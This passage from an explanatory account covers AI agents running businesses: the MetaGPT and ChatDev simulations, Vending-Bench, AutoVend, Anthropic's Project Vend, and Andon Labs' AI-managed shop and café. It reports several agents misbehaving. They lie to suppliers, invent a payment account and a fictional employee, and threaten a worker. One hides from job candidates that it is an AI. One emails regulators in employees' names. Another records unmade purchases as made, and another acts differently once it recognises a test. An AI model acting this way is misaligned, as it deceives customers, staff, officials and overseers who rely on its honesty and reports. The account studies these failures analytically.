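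The simulated companies are also short-lived. In the main version of MetaGPT, each project runs independently, so a company exists for about nine minutes and the next one starts with no experience. Hong and colleagues also tried a version in which each role reviews feedback from earlier projects and rewrites part of its own prompt, which is closer to a firm that learns.

The same paper describes something closer to Critch's network: DeepWisdom's AgentStore, a platform where agents list services and prices, and both people and other agents can buy them. Hong and colleagues present it as an outlook. ChatDev and MetaGPT do not test dealings between firms, since all their roles work for the same user. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) shows that failures differ when agents work for different parties and keep their own records. Some of the Berkeley failure types disappear, others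 become more acute, and new ones appear, such as never discovering that another agent could have done the job.

These experiments also lack market pressure. GPT-Engineer, a single agent, finished a program in 16 seconds, while ChatDev took about two and a half minutes to produce a better one. In Critch's story the faster firm wins the business, but here both programs went to a grader under no time pressure, and no customer had to choose between them.

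## How an agent runs a simulated shop for months

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent money it could lose, which the companies in ChatDev and MetaGPT lacked. The agent started with $500 and a vending machine and traded for months of simulated time. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses. Each task in the benchmark, such as ordering soda or changing a price, is easy for a language model, but the two wanted to know whether an agent would still do these tasks sensibly on day 100. They call this ability long-term coherence, and no business run by an agent can last without it.

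### The machine and its customers

The machine has twelve slots, half of them for large items, and the agent pays a fee of $2 a day to operate it. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

In most of the experiments, the model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. For anything older, the scaffold provides three places to keep notes: a scratchpad, a store of labelled facts such as a supplier's account number, and a database the model can search by meaning.

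The agent can send emails and search the web, but it can't operate the machine directly. A second agent, the sub-agent, stands in for a human worker. It fills the slots, collects the cash, sets the prices and counts the remaining stock. The simulation charges no wage for this work, although a real owner would have to pay someone to do it.

A formula takes the place of the customers. For each product, OpenAI's GPT-4o makes up a reference price, a number of base sales per day and a price elasticity, which determines how strongly sales react to price. The program then calculates

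sales = base sales × price effect × day and month × weather × variety

Suppose a can of soda has a reference price of $2, base sales of six a day and an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges $2.20, which is 10% above the reference price, sales drop by about 15%, to roughly five cans. Sales are higher on a sunny weekend in June than on a rainy Monday in February. A good mix of products also raises sales, but too many choices can cut them by as much as half. The program then adds random noise and caps sales at what the machine holds. The agent has to infer these effects from its sales.

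### One simulated day

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, followed much the same routine throughout its best run. In the morning it learned what the machine had sold and whether any email had arrived, and it checked its bank balance. One day it had 46 cans of Red Bull left, about a week's supply at six or seven sales a day and eight to ten at weekends. Because deliveries took a few days, the agent emailed a supplier to order 60 more at $1.95 each, or $117 in total.

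An order has to include the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account number for the supplier to charge. The supplier's reply arrives overnight. GPT-4o writes it using web search results about the real wholesaler. Meanwhile, the agent tells the sub-agent to restock the machine and asks how it went. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of the simulated day. Sonnet usually ended the day by writing a long summary in the scratchpad before moving on to the next morning.

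Even this run was wasteful. When the machine ran low on a product, Sonnet tended to order more instead of using the stock it already had in storage. It also never reread its daily summaries, though writing them may have helped it think.

### The first results

The score was the agent's net worth: its cash, the money still in the machine, and unsold stock valued at the wholesale price. Each model had five runs.

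| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67, the end of the run |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 |
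| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 |

Results varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs, but sold nothing in its worst one. OpenAI's o3-mini increased its net worth in four of five. Only one of these ten runs ended with more than $500 in cash, so most of the gains were in unsold goods or uncollected coins.

The scoring also did little to penalize agents that gave up. Simulated time passes only when an agent acts, so an agent that stops acting also stops paying the fee. As a result, Sonnet's worst run still scored $476, well above GPT-4o's average.

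The human was one person who spent five hours doing the model's job through a chat window, with the same tools and no prior knowledge of the task. They reached day 67 and were still selling. Sonnet's average was higher, but some of the models' runs lasted much longer (up to 222 days), so the human had less time to earn. The person thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they played, which sounds right, though a single run can't confirm it.

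### A late delivery becomes a federal case

Most of the breakdowns began when an agent assumed that an order had arrived before it had. A supplier's email gives the expected delivery date, but the goods sometimes don't come until later that day. When the agent tells the sub-agent in the morning to put them in the machine, the sub-agent reports an error. A person would check again in the afternoon, but many of the agents decided that something had gone badly wrong.

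In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days and lost $24, the agent also misremembered a rule and thought it would fail after ten days without sales. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, then announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee continued to appear, it reported a cyber crime to the FBI. It kept answering the scaffold's prompts to continue by saying that the business was dead.

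Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before a delivery had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It wrote to the supplier every day, shortening its deadlines for legal action from 30 days to one second. By then it was demanding $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its actions in ordinary sentences instead of using the format that triggers them, and took no action for about 1,300 messages.

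Agents rarely recovered, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did once. It declared its business a failure and complained about its existence for hundreds of messages. Then it began writing a story about itself in which the agent checks its inbox. It found that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock, tried again and sold some goods.

Each original mistake cost at most a few days of sales. The damage came from the agent's explanation of the mistake, which stayed in its history and which it treated as fact in everything it did next. An invented wholesaler could mislead Auto-GPT in the same way.

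### Was a full memory to blame?

Backlund and Petersson argue that the agents did not break down because their 30,000-token memory filled up. Sonnet's memory was full after 51 days on average, but its sales continued for another 51. Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day when memory filled up and the day when sales stopped was only 0.167, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

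That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems because it depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its memory on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. That doesn't show that full memories caused the failures either. An agent that uses few messages per day takes longer to fill its memory and also gets through more days before its messages run out, so the day its memory fills and the day it stops selling could be correlated for that reason alone.

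In a more direct test, Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger memories did worse. A shortage of memory would have produced the opposite result, though the test covered only one fairly weak model and results varied widely between runs. The transcripts also suggest that a shortage of memory wasn't the problem, since an agent that misreads a delivery date still has the email in its memory.

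They also tried removing the daily fee, which should have made the task easier for GPT-4o mini, but it sold no more than before. With no fee to pay, the agent often just waited for the next day.

### A full year with worse suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, released in 2025, keeps the $500 and the $2 fee but runs for a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, for example by offering one deal and delivering another, and even honest ones start with high prices. Deliveries run late, suppliers the agent has relied on can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders.

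The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Unsold stock doesn't count, so an agent can no longer raise its score by stockpiling goods, and it can't preserve its money by stopping work in the second week.

A simulated year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. In a talk covered by AI Engineer (2026), Petersson estimated that the benchmark is ten to a hundred times longer than some other tests of long tasks. He admitted that Claude had made the comparison chart and that he hadn't surveyed every benchmark.

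Scores have risen quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was an early leader with about $5,478. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached $8,018, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached $10,937. Claude Opus 5 then averaged $11,182. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) wrongly presents that average as the result of a contest between several models. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record scores and finds an increase of $822 a month. The differences between neighboring models are less certain. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by only $245, and Andon Labs gives a margin of plus or minus $2,094 for Opus 5's score.

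Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a balance of $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, less than Opus 5's, and only $5,422 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Sol, with $14,428, came second to Astra. Some of these agents saved money on purchases partly by lying to suppliers, so the balance doesn't measure business skill alone.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, which republishes the scores. Astra's balance is about a quarter of that. Epoch AI treats the estimate as the level of a skilled human, but it is a calculation of what a strategy could earn, and a real person facing the same dishonest suppliers might earn much less.

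The main obstacle for agents seems to have changed since 2025. In the first benchmark, every model in the main group used its tools much less after about 120 days. Andon Labs now finds that the top models keep a steady pace all year and get good prices, either by bargaining hard or by finding better suppliers. At least in this simulation, staying coherent for a year is no longer the main difficulty for these models, and most of the money they still fail to make is probably lost through poor business judgment.

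The simulated businesses can also pay for their own models. Andon Labs puts a year of fees to the model's provider at $810 for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Even Astra's fees are only about 5% of its profit. The simulation can't test whether the businesses could also pay for human help, because the person who refills the machine works for free.

More recently, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised it was taking a test and remembered from the original paper that each product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. This didn't help much, and it finished twelfth. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, treated customers' complaints as exam questions, and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. It was partly right about the supplier, since Andon Labs wrote the bankruptcies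 into the simulation. But the benchmark is a weaker guide to how an agent would run an actual shop when the agent behaves oddly because it thinks nothing is real.

### Twenty machines and 1,372 products

Other simulators appeared in 2026. RetailBench has an agent run a supermarket with ageing stock, late deliveries and limited cash. In MerchantBench, the agent runs an online store and sees some effects of its decisions soon and others much later. According to a comparison in *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), both draw on real commercial data. Like Vending-Bench, each gives the agent a single business to run.

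Shi and colleagues' benchmark gives one agent 20 vending machines in factories, campuses, housing blocks, offices and shopping areas. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and chooses from 1,372 products over 180 simulated days. Orders take three days to reach the warehouse that all the machines share, and goods expire 30 or 90 days later. Sending someone to a machine costs 35 yuan, so a visit to add four bags of crisps loses money.

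The customers are also more realistic than GPT-4o's guesses. Shi and colleagues estimated the popularity of products from six months of sales at 99 real machines. Let W be the total attraction of everything on a machine's shelves and U the weight of buying nothing. Then, apart from random variation,

purchases per day = U × W ÷ (U + W)

If W equals U, this gives half of U. Doubling the attraction of the shelves raises it to two thirds of U, an increase of only a third, so filling a machine with more and better products helps less and less. When tested against eight weeks of real sales that were not used in the estimates, the simulator's total volume was accurate to within 0.7%. Shi and colleagues did not check their assumptions about how buyers react to price.

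The researchers compared five language models with an ordinary inventory program. The program's central rule comes from a problem about a newspaper seller who must decide how many papers to buy each morning. If each missed sale costs 3 yuan in lost profit and each leftover paper costs 1 yuan, the seller should stock enough to meet demand on 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%, of days. The program estimates demand from the past 30 days, orders accordingly, refills the machines weekly and tests small price changes.

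| Manager | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation | Shelf space in use | Yuan gained per dollar of model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | 89% | 1,117 |
| Inventory program | 211 | – | 65% | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 61% | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 82% | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 32% | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 42% | 1,920 |

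All 15 language-model runs finished with more than they started with, and none ended in anything like the FBI affair. But only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the inventory program, which it did in all three of its runs. It cost roughly $240 a run, compared with $3 for DeepSeek. An owner could presumably do better by giving a cheap agent the inventory program as a tool and having the agent handle suppliers and surprises. AutoVend did not test this combination.

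These results don't settle whether agents get worse as they take on more sites or products, because Shi and colleagues did not run the same models on a single machine or with a short catalog. They do show where the agents had trouble. Every model chose a less profitable mix of products than the program did. Sonnet's mix was worth about half as much as a reference selection, and its shelves were completely empty on a quarter of machine-days. Sonnet and Kimi left machines empty while the products to fill them were in the warehouse.

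The winner, GPT-6.1 Sol, also had trouble distributing products among its sites. Shi and colleagues took the products it had chosen and calculated the best way to distribute them among the machines. Its actual arrangement fell 7% short of that optimum, compared with under 3% for the program. It won mainly by picking good products and keeping the machines full, although its prices were further from optimal than any other model's.

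More experience did not clearly help. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the half-year than early on, though changes in weather and stock may partly explain this. Individual mistakes are better evidence. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units left. The simulator rejected all four requests, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. Five days later it made the same four requests.

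## Project Vend: an AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's offices

In spring 2025, Andon Labs moved its shopkeeping agent from the simulation to the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it could lose real money. Andon Labs' founders recalled in *Reality*, a June 2026 Latent Space podcast episode, that the first version took about three days to build because the company reused most of the Vending-Bench code and replaced only the simulated parts. Anthropic provided the space and the model, and its employees were the customers.

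The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the prompt told Claudius that it owned the machine, that its task was to make a profit by selling popular products bought from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could also search the web and keep notes.

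Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge, and the prompt quoted an hourly fee for this work. They also played the wholesaler without Claudius knowing, and Claudius's email tool couldn't send real emails. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* adds that people reviewed the agent's purchase requests and stepped in when it got stuck. So Claudius made most daily decisions, but a person could stop any purchase.

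### A month of tungsten cubes

Andon Labs had expected Claudius to study its sales figures and adjust the selection of snacks. But employees soon found they could ask it for almost anything. One jokingly requested a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and the joke spread. TIME reported that Claudius ordered about 40 cubes and sold most at a loss. It had quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost.

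Over the month, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 according to TIME, or about $770 according to Inc.'s *That time AI ran a passive income small business*. The cubes caused the steepest drop.

Claudius also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Appeals to fairness worked well, such as complaining that another employee had a discount code. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and when someone pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, it called this an excellent point. It announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Claudius gave in easily on prices from its first weeks, so this behavior isn't drift.

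Other mistakes had little to do with kindness. Claudius charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge stocked with free ones, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. For a while it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that it had made up. This was potentially more serious than underpricing the cubes, because the shop could have received nothing for those sales.

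Claudius did parts of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch specialties when somebody asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it started a pre-order service after a customer suggested one. It also refused requests for dangerous or illegal goods.

In *Project Vend*, Willison says that as soon as he read about the setup, he wondered whether Anthropic's staff could be trusted not to trick the machine. They did trick it, and workers in an ordinary office would probably have done so less. But these customers mostly wanted amusement and a paperweight. A public shop that gave away valuable goods on request would attract people with stronger motives.

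### The shopkeeper in a blue blazer

On March 31, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee objected, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family the Simpsons, to sign its contract with Andon Labs.

The next morning Claudius promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes. Claudius became alarmed and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it noticed that the date was April 1. Its notes recorded a meeting, also invented, at which security staff explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave this explanation to its baffled customers and went back to work.

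Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. Some of the setup was deceptive. For instance, Claudius had been told it was using email when it was actually using Slack, and it had noticed such discrepancies. Like Gemini 2.0 Flash in Vending-Bench, Claudius happened to invent a story that led it back to its job, which an owner could hardly rely on.

### New tools and a merchandise department

Anthropic described the second phase in December 2025 in another report titled *Project Vend*. By then Claudius had moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then to Sonnet 4.5. It had a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. The two phases had no clear boundary because Anthropic and Andon Labs kept adjusting the setup.

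Many of the changes addressed specific mistakes. Claudius had sold goods below cost, so the inventory system now always showed the purchase price of each item. Claudius had also quoted prices without research, so it got a web browser for comparing suppliers, prices and delivery times. Payment links let it collect money before placing an order, which protected it from customers who might never pay. It also received a tool for setting reminders and customer relationship software to track customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. It still could not pay for anything itself, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person before each purchase.

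Andon Labs also split the work among several copies of Claudius. A single agent had been switching between perhaps ten Slack conversations about different orders, and service suffered. After the change, each copy handled its own conversations, and the copies shared some memory so that customers still seemed to be talking to one shopkeeper.

Anthropic considered a new procedure for product requests one of the most helpful changes. When a customer asked for a new product, the prompt now required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its quoted prices and delivery times increased but became more realistic. Anthropic concluded that bureaucracy matters because checklists preserve the lessons of past mistakes. An agent like Claudius, which could agree that a discount made no sense and offer it again the same week, may especially benefit from checklists because rules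 in its prompt are present for every request.

Another agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. Its most popular product was a stress ball with Anthropic's name on it, which had a profit margin above 40%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Hats with the shop's name, "Vendings and Stuff", sold at a 50% loss. Clothius made money on some tungsten cubes, especially after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to engrave them. Anthropic did not say whether the profit on the cubes covered the price of the machine.

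The shop went from heavy weekly losses in April and May 2025 to steady weekly profits from October, according to The Decoder. Yet Anthropic still joked that the shop was opening branches abroad when it could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. Anthropic also did not explain whether its profit figures accounted for the cost of the model and of the people who helped, so the figures don't show that the shop could have survived on its own revenue.

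### Seymour Cash

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, that ran on the same model. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back on a Slack channel. Petersson recalled that Andon Labs had prompted Cash very strongly to put profit first.

Cash sounded like an executive. In one message, it praised a day's revenue of $408.75, banned prices with a margin under 50%, and urged Claudius to "Build the empire." The shop had earned $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000, which left $12,350.80, but Cash put the gap at $12,287.25 in the same message.

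The effect on generosity was mixed:

| What customers received | Change after Cash arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | down about 80% |
| Free items | down by half |
| Store credits | doubled |
| Refunds | tripled |

Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with a customer, but approved about eight times as many.

Refunds can cost a shop much more than discounts. Suppose a T-shirt costs the shop $12 and sells for $20. At a 25% discount, the shop still earns $3. If it refunds the full price and the customer keeps the shirt, it loses $12, which cancels the profit from four discounted sales. Anthropic didn't publish the sums, so it is unclear whether the shop gave away less money overall. The company suspected that the shop had become profitable in spite of Cash.

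Backlund said that Cash, the manager, usually started out strict but allowed an exception once Claudius explained that a customer was in a difficult situation. After enough messages, the two agreed about everything. Sometimes they talked all night, and their employers woke up to long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Petersson guessed that after hours of conversation, the text in front of the agents was mostly each other's messages rather than news from the shop, so they fell back into being the helpful assistants they were trained to be. More forceful prompting eventually stopped the overnight conversations.

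### What made the shop profitable?

Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures and better tools, and says Cash added little because it shared Claudius's blind spots. The company traces many of the agents' problems to their training to be helpful, which led them to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Over a few months the shop got new models, tools, prompts, colleagues, products and locations, and Anthropic's employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. The old and new setups ran side by side only in a later trial, in which Wall Street Journal reporters tried to break both. Steady profits began in October, just after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so the better model may account for much of the improvement.

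The published numbers don't show that procedures worked better than management either. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, and Anthropic gave no comparable figure for the procedures. Anthropic credited better prompts with curbing unwise discounts, so Cash may have caused only part of the drop. But Cash may also have been more effective than its high approval rate suggests, because Claudius may have stopped proposing the worst deals if it expected Cash to refuse them.

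The best argument for Anthropic's view is that it's easy to see how the procedures would work. An agent that has to look up the cost of a cube before quoting a price is much less likely to sell it at a loss, even if it still tends to accommodate customers. Cash, by contrast, often had only Claudius's account of why a customer was deserving, and it tended to be persuaded by the same things as Claudius. Reviewers in simulated software companies have a similar weakness when they run on the same model as the programmer.

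Andon Labs could fairly easily test whether the shared model was the problem by putting Cash on a different model and changing nothing else. Backlund admitted in the podcast that the company had explored such arrangements too little. He also said that with a newer Sonnet model the two agents divided the work well. Cash developed new products, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests and no longer needed much help to avoid setting prices too low. This suggests that agents built on the same model can work together usefully when they have separate jobs, as Clothius already had, but it doesn't show that one can supervise another.

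The helpfulness explanation also doesn't fit some of the evidence. A customer once offered Claudius $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. An agent eager to please would have said yes, as would one focused on profit. Claudius's answer was close to what Andon Labs had wanted, however. Petersson said they had hoped it would wait for several people to ask for a product before stocking it.

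AI Weirdness' *When a chatbot runs your store* offers a rival explanation, that language models improvise and will follow whatever script the conversation suggests. This explains the blue blazer and the talk of transcendence better than helpfulness does, but it could explain almost any behavior after the fact. The helpfulness explanation at least predicts that different training would produce a tougher seller, and there are signs that it has. Petersson noticed that newer models behaved less like assistants, and some later agents in Vending-Bench got better prices partly by lying to suppliers.

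### The onion contract and the disputed election

An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a January price for a large amount of onions. Cash responded enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, with the two sides settling any difference from the actual January price in cash. If onions had risen to $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed the engineer $60.

Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, and Cash canceled the plan and apologized. Cash apparently relied on the employee's word, though it could have looked up the law. The agents had also priced the contract without asking whether it was allowed. Anthropic describes the contract as illegal, but the ban applies to contracts made on an exchange or under its rules, so it may not cover a private deal in an office. Claudius also overlooked employment law when it tried to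 hire someone to guard the fridge for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

The vote Claudius ran on a name for the chief executive went worse. By Petersson's account, one participant convinced Claudius that every Apple employee had voted for his suggestion, which added 164,000 votes. Another employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of Anthropic supported "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had proposed, and then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius lost track of what the vote was about and announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive.

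Accounts differ on how this ended. Anthropic reported that the project's overseers took back control and gave the job to Cash, as they had planned, while Petersson remembered that the human chief executive resigned the next day. People in a human company would have known who could vote and that a poll about a name can't appoint anyone. Claudius had no list of voters or rule about who could appoint its boss, and it accepted whatever the most confident person in the conversation told it.

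### After the experiment became boring

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quoted Petersson as saying that the office shop had done so well after six months that it became a bit boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better. Petersson sells this kind of system and gave no new figures.

By then Claudius and Cash could also buy things from Amazon through a browser. Backlund recalled that Cash once told Claudius not to make a purchase, but Claudius was already checking out and read the message too late. Backlund didn't say whether a person still had to approve such orders. If nobody does, the owners have given up a check that Anthropic considered necessary in 2025. That would be a very small version of what the boards do in Critch's story, though no competitor was forcing the shop to speed up.

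A related agent called Vendo had more trouble. Andon Labs had it buy supplies for a Fortune conference while about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters tried to trip it up. Vendo refused to buy firearms, even after one editor sent a forged letter on hotel letterhead to make the staff's requests look official. But when it received dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the delivery barely arrived in time.

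## AI managers of a San Francisco store and a Stockholm café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public, each managed by an AI agent. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, manages Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages Andon Café in Stockholm. Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's lunchroom, had sold snacks from a fridge that Andon Labs kept filled. Luna and Mona also had to hire staff, set their hours and decide what to do when someone didn't turn up.

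### Luna opens a boutique

According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. It gave Luna, an AI agent, $100,000 and a corporate credit card and told it to run a shop there. The founders believed AI-run shops were coming anyway, and they wanted to run the first one themselves and watch it closely. They said they had no plans for a chain.

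Luna decided to sell books, candles, art prints, games and branded merchandise. The books included Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a history of nuclear weapons. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, reports that Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. Luna also gave the shop its brand. Andon Market's website states a belief "in the analog" and promises "the most human kind of store", in a quotation signed "Luna, Owner".

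Within five minutes of starting, Luna had written a job description and posted it on several job sites, according to Claw Times, which cites Andon Labs' launch post. More than 100 people applied. Luna interviewed about 20 of them over Google Meet with its camera off, for 5 to 15 minutes each. It turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience, and hired two full-time workers.

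Luna hired the store's human staff, but the idea came from its initial instructions, which listed hiring an employee among its priorities, according to NBC News. Andon Labs, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, instead wrote that the store has human staff because Luna knew it needed them.

Luna did not tell candidates that it was an AI unless they asked. When one candidate remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" Andon Labs questioned the practice, and Luna answered that telling candidates would confuse them and probably put off good applicants. That reasoning makes sense for a shop that needs staff, but it is much worse for the applicants, who would presumably want to know that their boss would be an AI.

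### Mona opens a café

Andon Labs gave Mona short instructions to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself and ask for any new tools it needed, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts and obtained permits for handling food and seating customers outdoors, whereas Andon Labs had helped Luna with permits in San Francisco. Mona also wrote the menu and found suppliers, including some for baked goods.

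Mona advertised for baristas on Indeed and LinkedIn and hired two people after phone interviews. Nova News interviewed one of them, Grzelczak, for *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop*. He first thought the advert was a joke because it had appeared on April 1, but he got the job after talking to Mona for half an hour.

The café opened on April 18. Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* (2026) reports that customers can order from a barista, use their phones or chat with Mona, and that a large screen shows the café's revenue and balance in real time.

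In its first two weeks, Mona emailed city regulators in the names of two employees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. This is more serious than a bad supply order because an official who trusts such an email may hold the employee to statements the employee never made. Mona could have signed with its own name or the company's.

### Did business boom?

PYMNTS based its headline on sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,659, in two weeks. The Associated Press figures in Daily Sabah look much worse. The café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods since opening, but less than $5,000 of its original budget remained. TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* puts that budget at over $21,000.

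The two accounts are compatible. PYMNTS described the café's revenue, while the Associated Press also described its spending. Sales of $4,659 in two weeks come to about $333 a day. At that rate the café would have reached $5,700 around May 5, the date of the Associated Press photograph in Daily Sabah.

The budget had shrunk by more than $16,000. If the café's revenue went into the same account, Mona had spent more than $21,700 in total. Much of this went on one-time setup costs, so the early balance can't show whether the café lost money in an ordinary week. The balance left little room for mistakes, since $5,000 is about what the café sold in 15 days.

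Even the sales figure needs some caution, because many customers came to see a café run by a machine. Qahwa World reports 50 to 80 curious customers a day, which at $333 a day is roughly $4 to $7 each. HustleGPT had also made money from curiosity about AI. Mona seems to have tried to use the attention, since Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates* lists events Mona hosted, including one it ran at a loss to gain exposure.

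The café was apparently still operating in August 2026, when *Kom för sent till jobbet*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, described Mona as handling its purchasing, administration and staff matters. By then, either its sales had begun to cover its costs or Andon Labs had added money, and only the first would count as persistence. Andon Market had not made a profit by August. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to an SFGATE reporter's account, described the shop in its headline as having no customers and quickly losing money.

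### Eggs, gloves and candles

In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. It also bought 3,000 gloves and 6,000 napkins. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

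Luna's best-known mistake was milder. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle, as reported in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It also failed to schedule enough staff for busy weekends until it discussed the problem with Andon Labs.

Andon Labs considers poor memory one of the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts*. Poor memory could explain a large surplus of gloves, since an agent that no longer sees last week's order may place it again. Because gloves don't spoil, the agent may not notice the mistake.

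But memory problems explain the other purchases less well. Mona's plan for the eggs failed because it didn't account for what happens to an egg in a fast oven, which records of earlier orders wouldn't have shown. The canned tomatoes addressed a real problem, spoilage, but were unsuited to their intended use. Luna's candles were a poor choice of range, much like the product mixes that the agents in AutoVend chose even with all their sales data available. Better memory would probably prevent some repeat orders but not these mistakes.

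The staff partly solved this problem because they could provide information that only the designers could have supplied in a simulation. Baristas saw within minutes that the eggs were useless, but Mona had already paid for them.

### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

Luna's first dismissal of an employee drew far more attention than the candles. It began with an employee handbook, which Luna wrote after someone asked whether the store had basic workplace rules. Under the handbook's attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to shorter hours or dismissal (Mint, *First time an AI boss fires a human*).

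One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, the third late arrival would come at about the fourth shift. But Luna excused the lateness. Once, when the employee promised to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem and that the store would open then. The employee clocked in at 11:08. On a Sunday when the employee was working alone, the store opened 68 minutes late.

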